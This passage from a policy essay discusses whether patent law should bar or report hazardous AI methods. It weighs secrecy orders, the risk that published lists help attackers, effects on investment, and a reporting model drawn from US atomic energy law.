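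A company that expects to be refused a patent may prefer to keep its method as a trade secret. Wernick considers this a serious drawback in the case of surveillance technology, because researchers have used patents to learn how such systems work. Iliadis and Acker, for example, analysed the patents of Palantir, a data analysis company, to find out how its surveillance platform combines information from different sources.

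The argument is weaker for methods that could help someone make a weapon. Publishing how a surveillance system works helps the public hold its operator to account, but publishing a method for designing toxic compounds could help an attacker. Refusing a patent may not keep such a method secret either, because the US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, often before the examiner has finished. If the refusal came after publication, the method would be public and free for anyone to use. A secrecy order made before publication avoids this.

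A published list of barred methods could also help people misuse them. Examiners would need entries precise enough to compare with patent claims, and attackers could learn from those entries which procedures the government believes to be effective. A broad entry such as "training a model to find security flaws" would give an attacker no new information, but it would be too imprecise for examiners. Biology's agent list has less of this problem because someone who knows a virus's name still has to obtain the virus, whereas a skilled programmer may be able to reproduce an AI method from a good description.

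Officials could keep the list confidential, but then applicants could not check it in advance. The text of an outcome-based bar would reveal less, but if the office published refusals with the examiners' reasons, together they could reveal much the same list.

Supporters of a bar could reply that it would weaken the financial incentive to invent hazardous methods, because developers could not own them. David Kappos, a former head of the US patent office, objects to this same effect, arguing that limited access to patents will "depress investment in AI research and development". If he is right about AI in general, a narrow bar might usefully reduce investment in its most dangerous methods.

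The effect would probably be strongest on small companies that hoped to license the method, and weak on governments, criminals and large developers that use their methods internally. It would also reduce the reward for defensive uses of the same method. Kappos supports his wider argument with figures on how many quantum computing applications examiners rejected. Those figures do not measure how much investment fell, so it is unclear whether the lost incentive would outweigh the freedom to copy.

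### Proposals for a bar, and an alternative

There appears to be no published proposal to bar patents on hazardous AI methods as a class. The closest proposals would widen Europe's morality exception. Wernick reports that Grosse Ruse-Khan would ask whether an invention's predominant use is "helpful and not harmful". This test is much like the "principal purpose" test that failed in the fusion case. Pila would have patent offices assess the risks of emerging technologies with help from government, industry and others. That would give examiners some of the expertise they lack, but Wernick argues that another agency should do the assessment.

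Some proposals would instead expand what can be patented. In Senate testimony, the law professor Ryan Abbott (2023) recommended that regulators define AI by its function, but also that Congress make AI-generated inventions patentable.

The atomic energy law suggests a more modest role for patent offices. Its bar on patents is narrow, but its reporting rule is much wider. The patent office must tell the government's nuclear authorities, now the Department of Energy, about any application that discloses an invention useful in producing or using atomic energy. USPTO's *Statements to DOE and NASA* specifies that a report is not a finding that the invention belongs in that category. The examiner only has to recognise the subject and can leave experts to judge the danger.

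A similar rule for AI could use a broad list of methods to decide which applications experts should see. The experts could then apply an outcome test and, if necessary, ask for a secrecy order. Mistakes would do less harm than under a bar on patents, because a harmless application could continue. Wernick describes Spranger's related suggestion that patent offices notify human rights agencies about brain-technology patents that raised ethical questions but passed examination.

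The patent office would still see only the methods that people tried to patent. The atomic energy law partly closes this gap by requiring inventors who do not apply for a patent to report to the government within 180 days. Under a similar duty for AI, every developer would have to decide whether a new method was reportable, without an examiner judging it first.
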